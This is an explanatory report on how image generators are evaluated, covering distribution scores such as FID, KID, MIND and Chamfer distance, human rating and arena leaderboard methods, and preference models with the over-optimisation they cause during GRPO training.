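In a simple example, four real photographs, two taken by day and two by night, have values 0, 4, 20 and 24 on a single feature. With k = 1, each photograph's nearest neighbour is 4 units away, so the real neighbourhoods run from −4 to 4, 0 to 8, 16 to 24 and 20 to 28. Generator A makes images at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and Generator B makes them at 2, 12, 22 and 34.

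| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| Recall | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| Density | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Coverage | 2/4 | 4/4 |

All of A's images resemble photographs, but none show a night scene. B produces day and night scenes, but its images at 12 and 34 don't resemble any photograph. An illustrator who needs one good daytime picture would choose A. Someone training a detector to work at night would probably choose B and try to filter out the failures.

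Lee and Pak used precision and recall to explain their result. On the face sets, FID followed precision closely, while on ImageNet, Flickr30K and COCO it followed recall more closely. FID can therefore get worse on a broad reference set if extra steps make each image better but the generated set less varied.

The neighbourhood measures also have faults. If generator B made only its two bad images, at 12 and 34, each would have a neighbourhood reaching 22 units in both directions. Those neighbourhoods would contain all four photographs, so recall would still be perfect, although coverage would fall to zero. Neighbourhoods can also be too large in feature spaces with many dimensions. Vashist and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to copies of 5,000 photographs. The damage was visible, but precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every noise level. They also constructed two clearly different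 pentagons of points for which precision, recall and coverage are all 1 and the Fréchet distance is 0.

Precision also depends on k. For one generator, it rose from 0.52 at k = 1 to 0.78 at k = 3. At k = 1, real ImageNet photographs scored only 0.51 against other real photographs, so a precision of 0.5 does not mean that half the images look fake. Stein and colleagues found that precision did not consistently follow the human error rate, even when computed with features for which the Fréchet distance did.

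### What the replacement scores repair

**Kernel Inception Distance (KID)** removes the Gaussian assumption. *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced it in 2018. A kernel is a formula k that gives the similarity of two images from their features, and KID estimates

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are real images and y and y′ are generated ones. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is the average similarity between the sets. If the two distributions match, the terms cancel. KID uses Inception features and a cubic kernel. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026), a paper on a generator inspired by theoretical physics, reports KID because its estimate has no bias from sample size. But Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, points out that KID is still zero for two different distributions if their averages, covariances and third-order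 moments, which describe features such as lopsidedness, all agree.

**CMMD** (2024) also changes the features, replacing Inception-v3 with CLIP, and uses a bell-shaped kernel. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) groups it with KID as a score that needs no Gaussian assumption and has an unbiased estimate. However, Jia and colleagues warn that if the kernel's width is poorly chosen, the score needs many more images to detect a difference.

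**MIND**, the score that Berthet and colleagues propose, reduces the number of images needed and closes the gap that matching means and covariances leaves in FID. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a random direction in feature space and record how far each image lies along it.
2. Sort the real values and the generated values separately.
3. Pair the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, and average the squared differences.
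4. Repeat for many directions, average the results and multiply by a constant that brings them into FID's usual range.

For generator A above, the pairs are 0 with 1, 4 with 3, 20 with 5 and 24 with 7. The average squared difference is (1 + 1 + 225 + 289)/4 = 129. MIND is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the generator that replaced noon and midnight with dusk would not get a perfect score. Berthet and colleagues found that MIND worked as well with 5,000 images as FID did with 50,000, and was over 100 times faster to calculate. They tested it with Inception features and count its close correlation with FID as a strength. The correlation makes MIND useful for saving time, but it also means that most of FID's rankings, including the wrong ones, are repeated in MIND.

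**APEX** applies the same sorting method to features from CLIP or DINOv2. Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested it by damaging images from six collections, including chest X-rays and satellite photographs, and counting how often each score rose above its normal variation between undamaged samples. The CLIP version and CMMD each detected 96.7% of the damage, compared with 87.2% for FID. The CLIP version's score varied less than CMMD's between undamaged samples.

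Chen showed that FID can rate images that look like noise above real photographs. Starting from noise, he adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their features were close to those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 real photographs scored 58.6 (lower is better). Both values are high because the samples were small. Chen proposes ZID, which tests whether a difference could be due to chance and indicates its direction.

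ZID pools the real and generated images and measures how similar the images within each set are to one another, using three definitions of similarity. Each definition gives two numbers, one that responds mainly to a shift between the sets and one that compares their spread. The final score depends mostly on the most extreme of these six numbers. The program then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recalculates the score to see what chance alone would produce. The noise images scored 17.2 and the photographs 0.86, and none of 499 shuffles gave a score as high as 17.2. When the sets clearly differ in spread, the sign of the second number shows whether the generated set has too little or too much. For two diffusion models with strong guidance, it correctly showed too little spread. ZID scores are comparable only between tests that use the same number of images, the same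 features and the same reference set.

**Chamfer distance** uses plain distances instead of neighbourhoods, so it does not count a distant image as acceptable just because a neighbourhood is large. Vashist and colleagues report two scores, and lower is better for both. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. In the example above, generator A scores 1.5 for fidelity and 8 for coverage, while B scores 5.5 and 2. An evaluator can also look up which images contributed most to a bad score.

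Some current generators with similar FIDs differ widely in Chamfer distance. The GAN StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 have FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but their Chamfer-Fidelity is 76.2 and 58.0. A fast one-step generator called Priming-L has less than half DiT-XL/2's FID but scored slightly worse on both Chamfer measures. Vashist and colleagues support these rankings with sample images that look less realistic as the distance grows, and with the poor coverage of GANs, which researchers already knew to lack variety. Coverage also improves when an evaluator generates more images. For sets of real photographs, it improved from 10.57 with 10,000 images to 9.56 with 50,000. Vashist and colleagues consider this correct because a larger set leaves fewer gaps, but it makes comparisons fair only between equal numbers of images. A generator that copied photographs from the reference set would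 get a perfect Chamfer-Fidelity of zero.

Jia and colleagues compute **Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD)** from their image codes, and it is meant to take more account of appearance. It measures how much the real and generated sets differ in how often each code occurs and how often each pair of codes occurs side by side. The single-code frequencies show whether a generator uses the right visual elements, and the pair frequencies show whether it combines them in the usual way. In their tests, CHD stabilized with about 1,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000.

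### How well the replacements agree with people

Gallegati and colleagues compared scores with human ratings in two tests. In the first, people rated photographs that had been deliberately damaged, for example by blurring. In the second, the researchers grouped images from ten generators by source and by rating, and compared each group with real photographs. Jia and colleagues used HPDv3, a collection of human preferences, to rank nine generators and a set of real images. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the ranking by score matches the human ranking exactly and 0 means no relation.

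| Score | Damaged photographs (Gallegati and colleagues) | Generated images (Gallegati and colleagues) | Nine generators and real images (Jia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| KID | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| CMMD | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |
| APEX with DINOv2 | 0.81 | 0.71 | not tested |
| CHD | not tested | not tested | 0.87 |

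FID did slightly better than the newer scores on deliberately damaged images and much worse than most of them on generated images. This fits the earlier evidence that FID detects blur and noise but is unreliable for comparing good generators. DINOv2 features did well in both studies, which supports Stein and colleagues' choice of those features with evidence from images they had not used. The studies disagree about CMMD, which did much better than FID in one and worse in the other.

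These correlations rest on few cases, and each study's results favoured the score that its own team had proposed. In a further test on six generators, Jia and colleagues reported correlations of 0.77 for FID and 0.83 for CHD, but the scores printed beside them yield only about 0.26 and 0.54, which still puts CHD ahead.

Gallegati and colleagues also tested LPIPS, which measures how different two images look. The generated images had no originals, so the researchers paired each one with an unrelated photograph. LPIPS still had a correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, higher than any of the distribution scores. Yet the distance between a generated picture of a dog and an unrelated photograph of a kitchen doesn't measure how well the dog is drawn. The rating groups probably differed in some general feature, such as texture or style, that affected both the human ratings and LPIPS. A distribution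 score could agree with human ratings through the same kind of coincidence.

### Closeness to a reference set

The replacements differ in the features they use, the distance they compute and the number of results they report, but all of them measure how close a set of generated images is to a set of real ones. Fixing the problems caused by the Gaussian assumption or the sample size makes that measurement more accurate, but it doesn't add any information about what the images are for.

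A new batch of real photographs from the same source as the reference set would therefore do very well on all of these scores. FDr⁶, for example, is defined so that validation photographs score 1. But an architect who needs a picture of an unbuilt station could not use any of these photographs.

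## What human ratings of images measure

A person can judge an image without a reference set. The architect who needs a picture of an unbuilt station could say whether a generated one suits that purpose, but researchers who study image generators seldom ask raters that. They usually ask whether an image is real or generated, how good it is on a scale from 1 to 5, or which of two images the rater prefers.

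### "Is this real or generated?"

Stein and colleagues' human error rate comes from asking raters this question about one image at a time. Zhou, Luccioni and colleagues had used the same question earlier, in *Establishing an Evaluation Metric to Quantify Climate Change Image Realism* (2019), to test a generator that adds floodwater to a photograph of a street. They applied 20 styles of flooding to each of 25 photographs, producing 500 test images. Each rater labelled 25 of these and 25 photographs of real floods, with no time limit. No rater saw the same street in two styles, because the repetition would have revealed that the images were generated. The score for each style was the share of its labels that were "real".

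The two studies count the answers differently. A rater who called every image real would give every flood style a perfect score under Zhou and colleagues' method. Under Stein and colleagues' method, the same rater would have a 50% error rate on an even mixture of photographs and generated images, the same as guessing.

Zhou and colleagues wanted the pictures to raise public interest in climate change. They cite research suggesting that messages work better when they are emotional and personally relevant, but their raters looked at streets chosen by the researchers, and the study measured only realism. Viewers might be alarmed by a rough drawing of their own street under water but unmoved by a convincing picture of a flood. The raters' answers support only a claim about how realistic the sample images look, and only for subjects that a camera could have recorded. Asking whether the road crew's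 grey plan is real or generated would not show whether anyone could use it to place a barrier.

### "Rate this from 1 to 5"

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol in which raters see a caption and an image, then rate how real the image looks and how well it matches the caption. They don't learn what the image will be used for. Otani and colleagues chose ratings over comparisons because an image's rating doesn't depend on the other images being evaluated, although they acknowledge that comparisons are easier and tend to produce more consistent answers.

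They tested two wordings on 200 images, half of them photographs and half from the generator Stable Diffusion. To measure how well raters agreed, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D/Dₑ

Here D is the disagreement between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict. With the usual vague labels, alpha was 0.07 for the caption match and 0.18 for image quality. More specific labels raised these to 0.26 and 0.39. The gain for image quality is harder to interpret because the new wording also changed the question from general quality to whether the image looked AI-generated.

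The choice of raters affected the scores even more. Otani and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and repeated the test with different requirements for who could take part.

| Raters admitted | Agreement on realism (α) | Median seconds per task | Realism of Stable Diffusion images | Realism of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced adults | 0.11 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
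| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, after passing a short test | 0.37 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Adults with the site's "Masters" status | 0.53 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

Stable Diffusion's average fell by more than a point between the first group and the last. Otani and colleagues suspect that the fastest group was not paying attention. An average of 3.8 in one study and 2.7 in another may therefore reflect different raters rather than different generators. Ratings can support comparisons within a study, on the quality that raters were asked about. As with Wolfe's radiologists, the ratings don't show how well anyone would do a task with the image.

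### "Which do you prefer?"

In a preference test, the rater sees two images made from the same prompt and picks one. Some researchers supply a criterion. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), for example, gives raters a checklist of what the prompt requires and instructs them to ignore style when judging prompt adherence. Without a criterion, raters apply their own. A vote doesn't record why the rater chose an image or how strongly they preferred it, and one image wins even when both are useless. Developers use such votes to train networks that predict people's choices.

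To turn votes into a ranking, the operators of public leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each generator a score R. They report it on the scale of Elo, the rating system for chess players. The probability that voters prefer A to B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A gap of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time, a gap of 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. The fitted scores are the ones that make the actual votes most probable. With two generators, if A wins 64 votes out of 100, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or 100 points. With many generators, a program fits all the scores together, so it can estimate the gap between two of them even if few voters have compared them directly. Chess ratings traditionally change after each game because players improve or decline, but a fixed version of a generator doesn't, so it makes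 sense to fit all its votes at once.

Only the gaps between scores have a meaning, since adding 500 points to every score would leave all the predictions the same.

The model also assumes that each generator has a single strength, regardless of the voter or prompt. Suppose one third of voters rank three generators A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. A then beats B in two thirds of votes, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

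### The public arenas at the end of 2026

Arena, which began as a site for comparing chatbots, lets anyone vote. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor writes a prompt, compares outputs from two anonymous models and chooses the one that "best fits your needs". Arena's *FAQ* adds that the models' names appear after the vote, and that votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. Some models appear in more comparisons than others, and Arena reweights the votes to correct for this.

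The testing company Artificial Analysis controls more of the process. Its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company writes its own prompts, generates one image per prompt from each model, and shows pairs of images to private evaluators it has screened. The evaluators see short hints about what to look for and must wait a minimum time before voting. Each prompt belongs to one of ten uses, such as advertising or architecture, and tests one of nine abilities, such as lettering or anatomy. Every combination of use and ability has equal weight in the overall score. The company began with public voters, as Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* describes.

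Arena's voters may know exactly what they need an image for, but the leaderboard's readers don't. Readers of the other leaderboard know each prompt's intended use, but its evaluators don't need the images for any task of their own.

Both companies report the uncertainty in their scores. Arena publishes a range of ranks for each model, based on whether its margin of error overlaps with those of others. On April 9, Arena (2026) had a Google model leading its portraits category with 1,262 points, plus or minus 9. An OpenAI model had 1,259 ± 8 and another Google model 1,247 ± 7, so the leader could have ranked from first to third. By November 29, Arena (2026) listed 88 models and 953,510 votes in its art category. The top two, both from OpenAI, were 4 points apart, which gives the leader a predicted win rate of 50.6% against the other. Artificial Analysis treats every vote as independent when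 it calculates its intervals, and notes that they may be slightly too narrow if votes by the same evaluator or on the same prompt are related.

Each month Artificial Analysis retires some prompts, including those on which the higher-ranked model wins about as often as it would by chance. Such a prompt may be uninformative, or some lower-ranked models may be unusually good at that kind of picture. In the second case, removing the prompt would hide a difference that matters to some users.

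Model developers can also use an arena to choose what they release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Arena's chatbot rankings, found that a few companies had been able to test many versions privately and publish only the best. Selecting the highest of several uncertain scores inflates the result. If ten versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Arena replied that its rules for such tests dated from March 2024 and that it would state explicitly that every developer could test several versions. Under its current policy, Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has enough new votes from after the release. These votes correct the inflated score, but the developer has still selected the version that voters liked best.

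Arena earns money by selling evaluations to companies, including model developers, while Artificial Analysis states that it accepts no payment for listings or favourable results. Developers use the rankings in their publicity. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported the model's rank and a 79-point gain over its predecessor, which gives it a predicted win rate of 61% against the older model. The gain supports the claim that voters preferred the new model, but a buyer would still need to know what kinds of images the voters had requested.

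### When the votes mix purposes

Suppose 70% of the votes comparing generators A and B are on portraits and 30% are on diagrams. Voters prefer A's portraits 60% of the time but its diagrams only 30% of the time.

| Prompts | Share of votes | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 70% | 60% | 70 |
| Diagrams | 30% | 30% | −147 |
| All | 100% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% | 7 |

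Suppose people vote between images from two generators, A and B, and 70% of the votes are on portraits and 30% on diagrams. A wins 60% of the portrait votes and 30% of the diagram votes, so it ranks first overall with 51%, although B is the better choice for someone who needs diagrams. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would only make the 51% more precise. If portraits and diagrams had equal weight, A's overall win rate would be 45% and B would lead by 10 points. B takes first place whenever portraits make up less than two thirds of the votes, so the overall winner depends on what people happen to request.

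Arena's visitors request some kinds of image much more than others. After analysing over 4 million prompts, Arena classed about 43% as photorealistic or cinematic and about 10% as 3D imaging, with some prompts in more than one category. It concluded that a single leaderboard was no longer enough and added seven category rankings. In January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but 6th for portraits. Arena also filtered out about 15% of prompts, such as requests for a video or a written résumé. Strong models' scores then rose and weak models' scores fell, presumably because votes on those prompts had been close to random.

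Category rankings help if the category matches the image's purpose, but Arena sorts prompts mainly by subject and style, and none of its seven categories is for diagrams. Artificial Analysis includes diagrams under "Productivity & Knowledge Work", but its evaluators choose the diagram they prefer without having to wire a circuit from it, so an attractive diagram with two wires swapped could win.

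### The Human Creativity Benchmark

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 professionals in 13 countries gave both preferences and separate ratings for work made from 93 prompts. Contra, which runs a network of freelance creative professionals, conducted the study and recruited the raters from that network. The work covered advertising images, brand images, product videos, web landing pages and desktop apps, so only two of the five fields involved still images.

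The prompts followed three phases of a commission. Ideation looks for a promising direction, mockup develops it, and refinement makes specific corrections to nearly finished work. For each prompt, four anonymous models produced an output, and the raters went through these steps:

1. They read the prompt, which stayed on screen with any reference images.
2. They compared the four outputs two at a time, six comparisons in all, and chose the one they preferred.
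3. They explained what had influenced their choices.
4. They rated each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. Usability meant how well the output would work in the context of the prompt and campaign.

Hopkins and colleagues report 5,940 pairwise judgements, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments. Five raters making six comparisons on each of 93 prompts would produce 2,790 comparisons, which is closer to the 3,174 in the public dataset. The 5,940 figure may count each comparison twice, once for each model.

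The ratings of advertising images at the refinement stage show how much scores for the three qualities can differ. The last column gives the share of pairwise comparisons that each generator won.

| Generator | Prompt adherence | Usability | Visual appeal | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 4.13 | 3.73 | 3.23 | 58% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 4.00 | 4.23 | 3.90 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 4.03 | 3.53 | 2.97 | 39% |
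| Flux 2 Pro | 3.63 | 3.67 | 3.00 | 46% |

Gemini 3 Image followed the prompt about as well as Seedream 4.5, but raters found its images much less usable and less attractive, and it won the fewest comparisons. GPT Image 1.5 and Seedream 4.5 won equally often, so a buyer who saw only the comparison results would not know that Seedream scored half a point higher on usability. Each rating averages about 30 scores, from five people and six prompts, so the 0.03 gap between Gemini and Seedream on prompt adherence amounts to a single point from one rater.

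The three ratings are not always so distinct. At the refinement stage, the correlation between usability and visual appeal across the study was 0.82. Outputs rated 5 for usability finished in the top two 84% of the time, compared with 10% for those rated 1. These professionals' preferences were therefore related to usability, as they judged it. Ji and colleagues used commissioned designs to investigate a separate question, whether a client would pay for the image.

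Rankings changed between phases. For advertising images, Gemini 3 Image won 51% of comparisons at ideation and 63% at mockup, then dropped to last place at refinement. Seedream 4.5 won 46% at ideation, 35% at mockup and 58% at refinement. For brand images, GPT Image 1.5 led at ideation with 63%, but Gemini 3 Image led the two later phases with 63% and 66%. The raters' comments suggest that one reason was a growing focus on lettering. A model that made an exciting first sketch could lose at refinement because it spoiled the lettering, and in advertising, mentions of typography rose from 3% at ideation to about 34% at refinement.

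Hopkins and colleagues go further and say that no model led all three phases in any field, but that depends on how they count. By comparisons won, GPT Image 1.5 led or tied for the lead in every phase of advertising. Gemini 3 Image led every phase for brand images by the paper's second set of win rates, in which the four models' shares add up to roughly one. The rankings still change a lot between phases, but with so few prompts per phase, the choice of prompts could explain some of the changes.

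The study's central claim is that disagreement over taste is not measurement error. One professional found an advertising image by Flux 2 Pro "editorial and stylish", another found it heavy and cheap-looking, and its marks for visual appeal ran from 1 to 4. Hopkins and colleagues argue that neither rater was wrong, because there is no correct mark. They found consistently higher agreement on prompt adherence than on visual appeal, as one would expect if the first has checkable answers and the second depends partly on taste. They conclude that developers should make models reliable where professionals agree and adjustable where they don't.

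An average can hide this kind of disagreement. If five raters all give one advertisement a 3 and give another 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, both average 3. But a client who shares the first two raters' taste would much prefer the second advertisement.

The argument is convincing for taste in general, but low agreement alone can't show that a particular disagreement is about taste. Tired or careless raters also disagree, and Otani and colleagues got very different levels of agreement by changing who could take part. Asking the same people again a week later would help separate the causes, since a real difference in taste should persist. Contra also has a commercial interest in concluding that professional taste matters, although others can check part of the analysis using the public data.

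### Agreement and reporting

Readers can weigh such results only if researchers report how they collected them. In 2023, Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found that 17 had no human evaluation. Of the other 20, only four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well raters agreed. Many used fewer than 100 images per model. In Otani and colleagues' own test with everyday captions, the ranking became stable only with more than 500. The number needed depends on how similarly the models perform, but the Human Creativity Benchmark's six advertising prompts per phase are few by comparison.

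Several papers from 2026 report much more about their human ratings. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a test of images containing long texts, collected three ratings per image, gave Krippendorff's alpha for each quality and showed the screen the raters used. It also gave a margin of error for how well its automatic ranking matched the human one. *DynT2I-Eval* states the raters' pay, about $10 an hour. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) collected three judgements on each of 160 pairs of images, and they were unanimous for 73.8% of the pairs. These examples of good reporting do not show how common it has become.

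Researchers have also begun to fit the question to the quality they want to measure. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions to check things like whether an object is present or the count is right. For visual faults, it compares ratings on a scale with having raters paint over the faulty areas. Someone who has to repair the image will find the painted areas more useful than a low rating.

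Raters can agree less on difficult prompts even when the protocol stays the same. In Otani and colleagues' study, alpha for prompt adherence was 0.48 on everyday captions but 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately hard prompts with long descriptions and rare words. Ratings may therefore be least dependable for the elaborate requests that professional work often involves. High agreement isn't enough either, because people who have never wired a circuit could all agree on which of two wiring diagrams looks better without knowing whether either is correct.

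### When preference is the purpose

The purpose of an image made for decoration or entertainment is largely to be liked. Someone who wants a new phone background needs an image they like, and nobody else has to use it. In the notation F(S; o, t), that person is the observer o, choosing a background is the task t, and the value u is how much they enjoy the result. A vote on Arena by someone who wrote the prompt and wants the picture is therefore nearly a direct test of fitness for purpose, and a better one than an expert's assessment or a distance from real photographs would be.

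This reply is right about a large class of images, so arena rankings are a sensible starting point for people choosing a generator for fun. It applies less well to the average of many people's votes, because people have most reason to differ on matters of taste. It also holds only if a choice made within a minute predicts how someone will feel about a picture they see every day for months. A ranking based on one person's votes avoids the problem with averages. Hugging Face reported when the Artificial Analysis arena opened that visitors could get a personal ranking of the models after 30 votes.

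## Models trained to predict human preference

People can't vote on every image when a developer needs scores for a million of them, so researchers train networks to predict which of two images people would choose. Such a network, called a preference model or reward model, takes a prompt and an image and returns one number.

### From choices to a score

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built what they describe as the first general-purpose preference model for generated images. They worked in four steps:

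1. They collected prompts that real users had written, with four to nine generated images for each.
2. Trained annotators rated every image for prompt adherence, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst.
3. The researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine images gives up to 36 pairs, and the 8,878 usable prompts gave 136,892.
4. They trained a network to give the better image in each pair the higher score. It started from BLIP, a network that had already learned to match images with text.

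For a prompt T, a chosen image x₁ and a rejected image x₂, training reduces the loss

−log σ(f(T, x₁) − f(T, x₂)),

where f is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the gap between two scores into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry model does for generators. If the chosen image scores 2 points higher, the network has given the human choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If the chosen image scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13, so training changes the network much more. As with arena scores, only the gaps have a meaning, and here only those between images for the same prompt.

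PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) family use the same method with different data. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of over 500,000 examples. According to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), the examples came from a website where users wrote prompts, compared the resulting images and picked one or declared a tie. HPSv2 was trained on 798,000 choices, according to *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026). Both models started from CLIP. HPSv3 uses a larger vision-language model, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) puts its training data at about a million pairs.

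The instructions to raters also differed, according to a comparison in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). Pick-a-Pic told users to "Click the image you personally prefer", the HPS collections mixed personal taste with prompt adherence and image quality, and ImageReward's annotators had no instruction about taste. All three kinds of answer became a single number called human preference.

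### How well the scores agree with people

ImageReward predicted 65.1% of its annotators' choices on prompts outside its training data, which is close to the 65.3% rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. CLIP predicted 54.8%, and guessing would get 50%. Averaging over many images removes some of the error. When Xu and colleagues ranked six generators themselves, ImageReward's average scores put all six in the same order, while FID's ranking had almost no correlation with theirs (0.09). But averaging can't remove an error that always favours the same kind of image.

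The newest member of the HPS family among recent publications is *HPSv3++* (2026), which reports how often several models predict the human choice in the two older collections:

| Preference model | Choices by ImageReward's annotators | Choices by Pick-a-Pic users |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.2% |
| HPSv3++ | 66.0% | 70.5% |

ImageReward and PickScore are each more accurate on choices from their own collection. HPSv3++ is slightly less accurate than HPSv3 on both collections, but it was designed to judge images from newer generators. On HPSv3's test set, which includes such images, HPSv3++ reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3.

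HPSv3++ also reached 88.1% for prompt adherence and 79.1% for appearance on a new collection of images from the generator Qwen-Image. These figures probably overstate its agreement with people. After annotation, the researchers checked every label against two models, one of them HPSv3, and discarded any pair on which both models disagreed with the human. That removed about a third of the prompt-adherence pairs and 29% of the appearance pairs. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but others must have been real preferences that are hard for models to predict.

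Preference models also rank the same images differently. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) tested ways of choosing a promising starting point for a generator. HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore scored images from the selected starting points higher than ordinary ones at least half the time, but ImageReward usually scored the ordinary ones higher. For one prompt that asked for four dogs, two methods produced four dogs and got the top scores on HPSv2 and HPSv3, but ImageReward gave one of those two images its lowest score.

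### Three uses, and why they conflict

Developers evaluate an image generator by averaging the scores that a preference model gives its images. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) still does this with PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. Developers also use the scores to filter images, either by generating several and keeping the one with the highest score or by selecting images for a training set. They also train generators to produce images that score higher. A related method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it starts each image.

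A developer who filters or trains with a preference model learns almost nothing by evaluating the result with the same model. Suppose each image's score is its true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer makes 100 images and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will be about 3.5 points above average, but only half of that gain is quality. The other half is error. Now suppose the scores vary by the same amount but consist entirely of error. The highest score will still be about 3.5 points above average, with no gain in quality. Because the score rises equally in both cases, it can't distinguish them. A second model with unrelated errors could, because its score for the chosen image would be about 1.8 points above average in the first case and about average in the second.

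In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on several preference models in turn. Training on PickScore raised its average PickScore from 22.03 to 22.72, the largest rise on that score in the study. But its score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, fell from 0.69 to 0.66, and the colour component fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Training on HPSv2 produced the highest HPS score but slightly lowered PickScore.

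### How over-optimisation happens

Over-optimisation means pushing a score so far that it keeps improving while the thing it stood for gets worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, traced one way in which this happens during reinforcement learning. They studied a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), using the generator FLUX.1-dev. It works as follows:

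1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt. Wang and colleagues used eight.
2. A preference model scores each image.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The answer is the image's advantage.
4. The program changes the generator to make images with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

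The division in step 3 keeps updates at a similar size for every prompt, but it does so even when the images hardly differ. The following invented scores, for groups of four, show the effect:

| Group | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different images | 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.045 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Nearly identical images | 0.280, 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 | 0.0011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

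The score gaps in the first group are 40 times as large as those in the second, yet both groups change the generator by the same amount. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. They found that HPSv2 and another preference model, UnifiedReward, each often gave very similar scores to different images made from the same prompt.

Magnified differences do more harm when they come from a consistent bias, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of prompts. Suppose a preference model gives slightly higher scores to more saturated colours. When eight images are otherwise equal, the most saturated one gets a large advantage, and the generator learns to make saturated images more often. The next group is more saturated overall, but its most saturated image still scores highest, so saturation keeps increasing.

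In the experiments, HPSv2 scores kept rising during training, but at around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the score also rose while the images drifted more slowly into an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 scores were more tightly clustered, which fits the explanation, but two preference models are too few to establish it.

Later stages of training may make the problem worse, because a generator's images become more alike. *HPSv3++* reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during one training run. The HPSv3++ model takes the stage of training as an extra input and spreads its scores more widely at later stages, with the standard deviation rising from 1.23 to 2.67 in the same comparison. The wider spread helps only if it separates better images from worse ones. If a model doubled every gap between scores,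 the standard deviation would double and the advantages would be unchanged. A test with people offers more direct evidence that HPSv3++ is an improvement. Twelve annotators compared images from two versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts and chose the version trained on HPSv3++ over the one trained on HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons.

### Training on comparisons instead of scores

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces each image's score with a win rate. A model compares every pair of images in the group and picks the better one. For a group of G images, the win rate of image i is

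wᵢ = (number of other images that i beats) / (G − 1).

In a group of eight, an image that beats five others has a win rate of 5/7. The program then calculates advantages from the win rates as before. The margin of a win does not count, so an image that already ranks first gets no further reward for even stronger colours. With a clear ranking of all eight, the top image gets an advantage of 1.53, whereas an image that stands out from seven equal ones gets 2.65 when the program uses scores.

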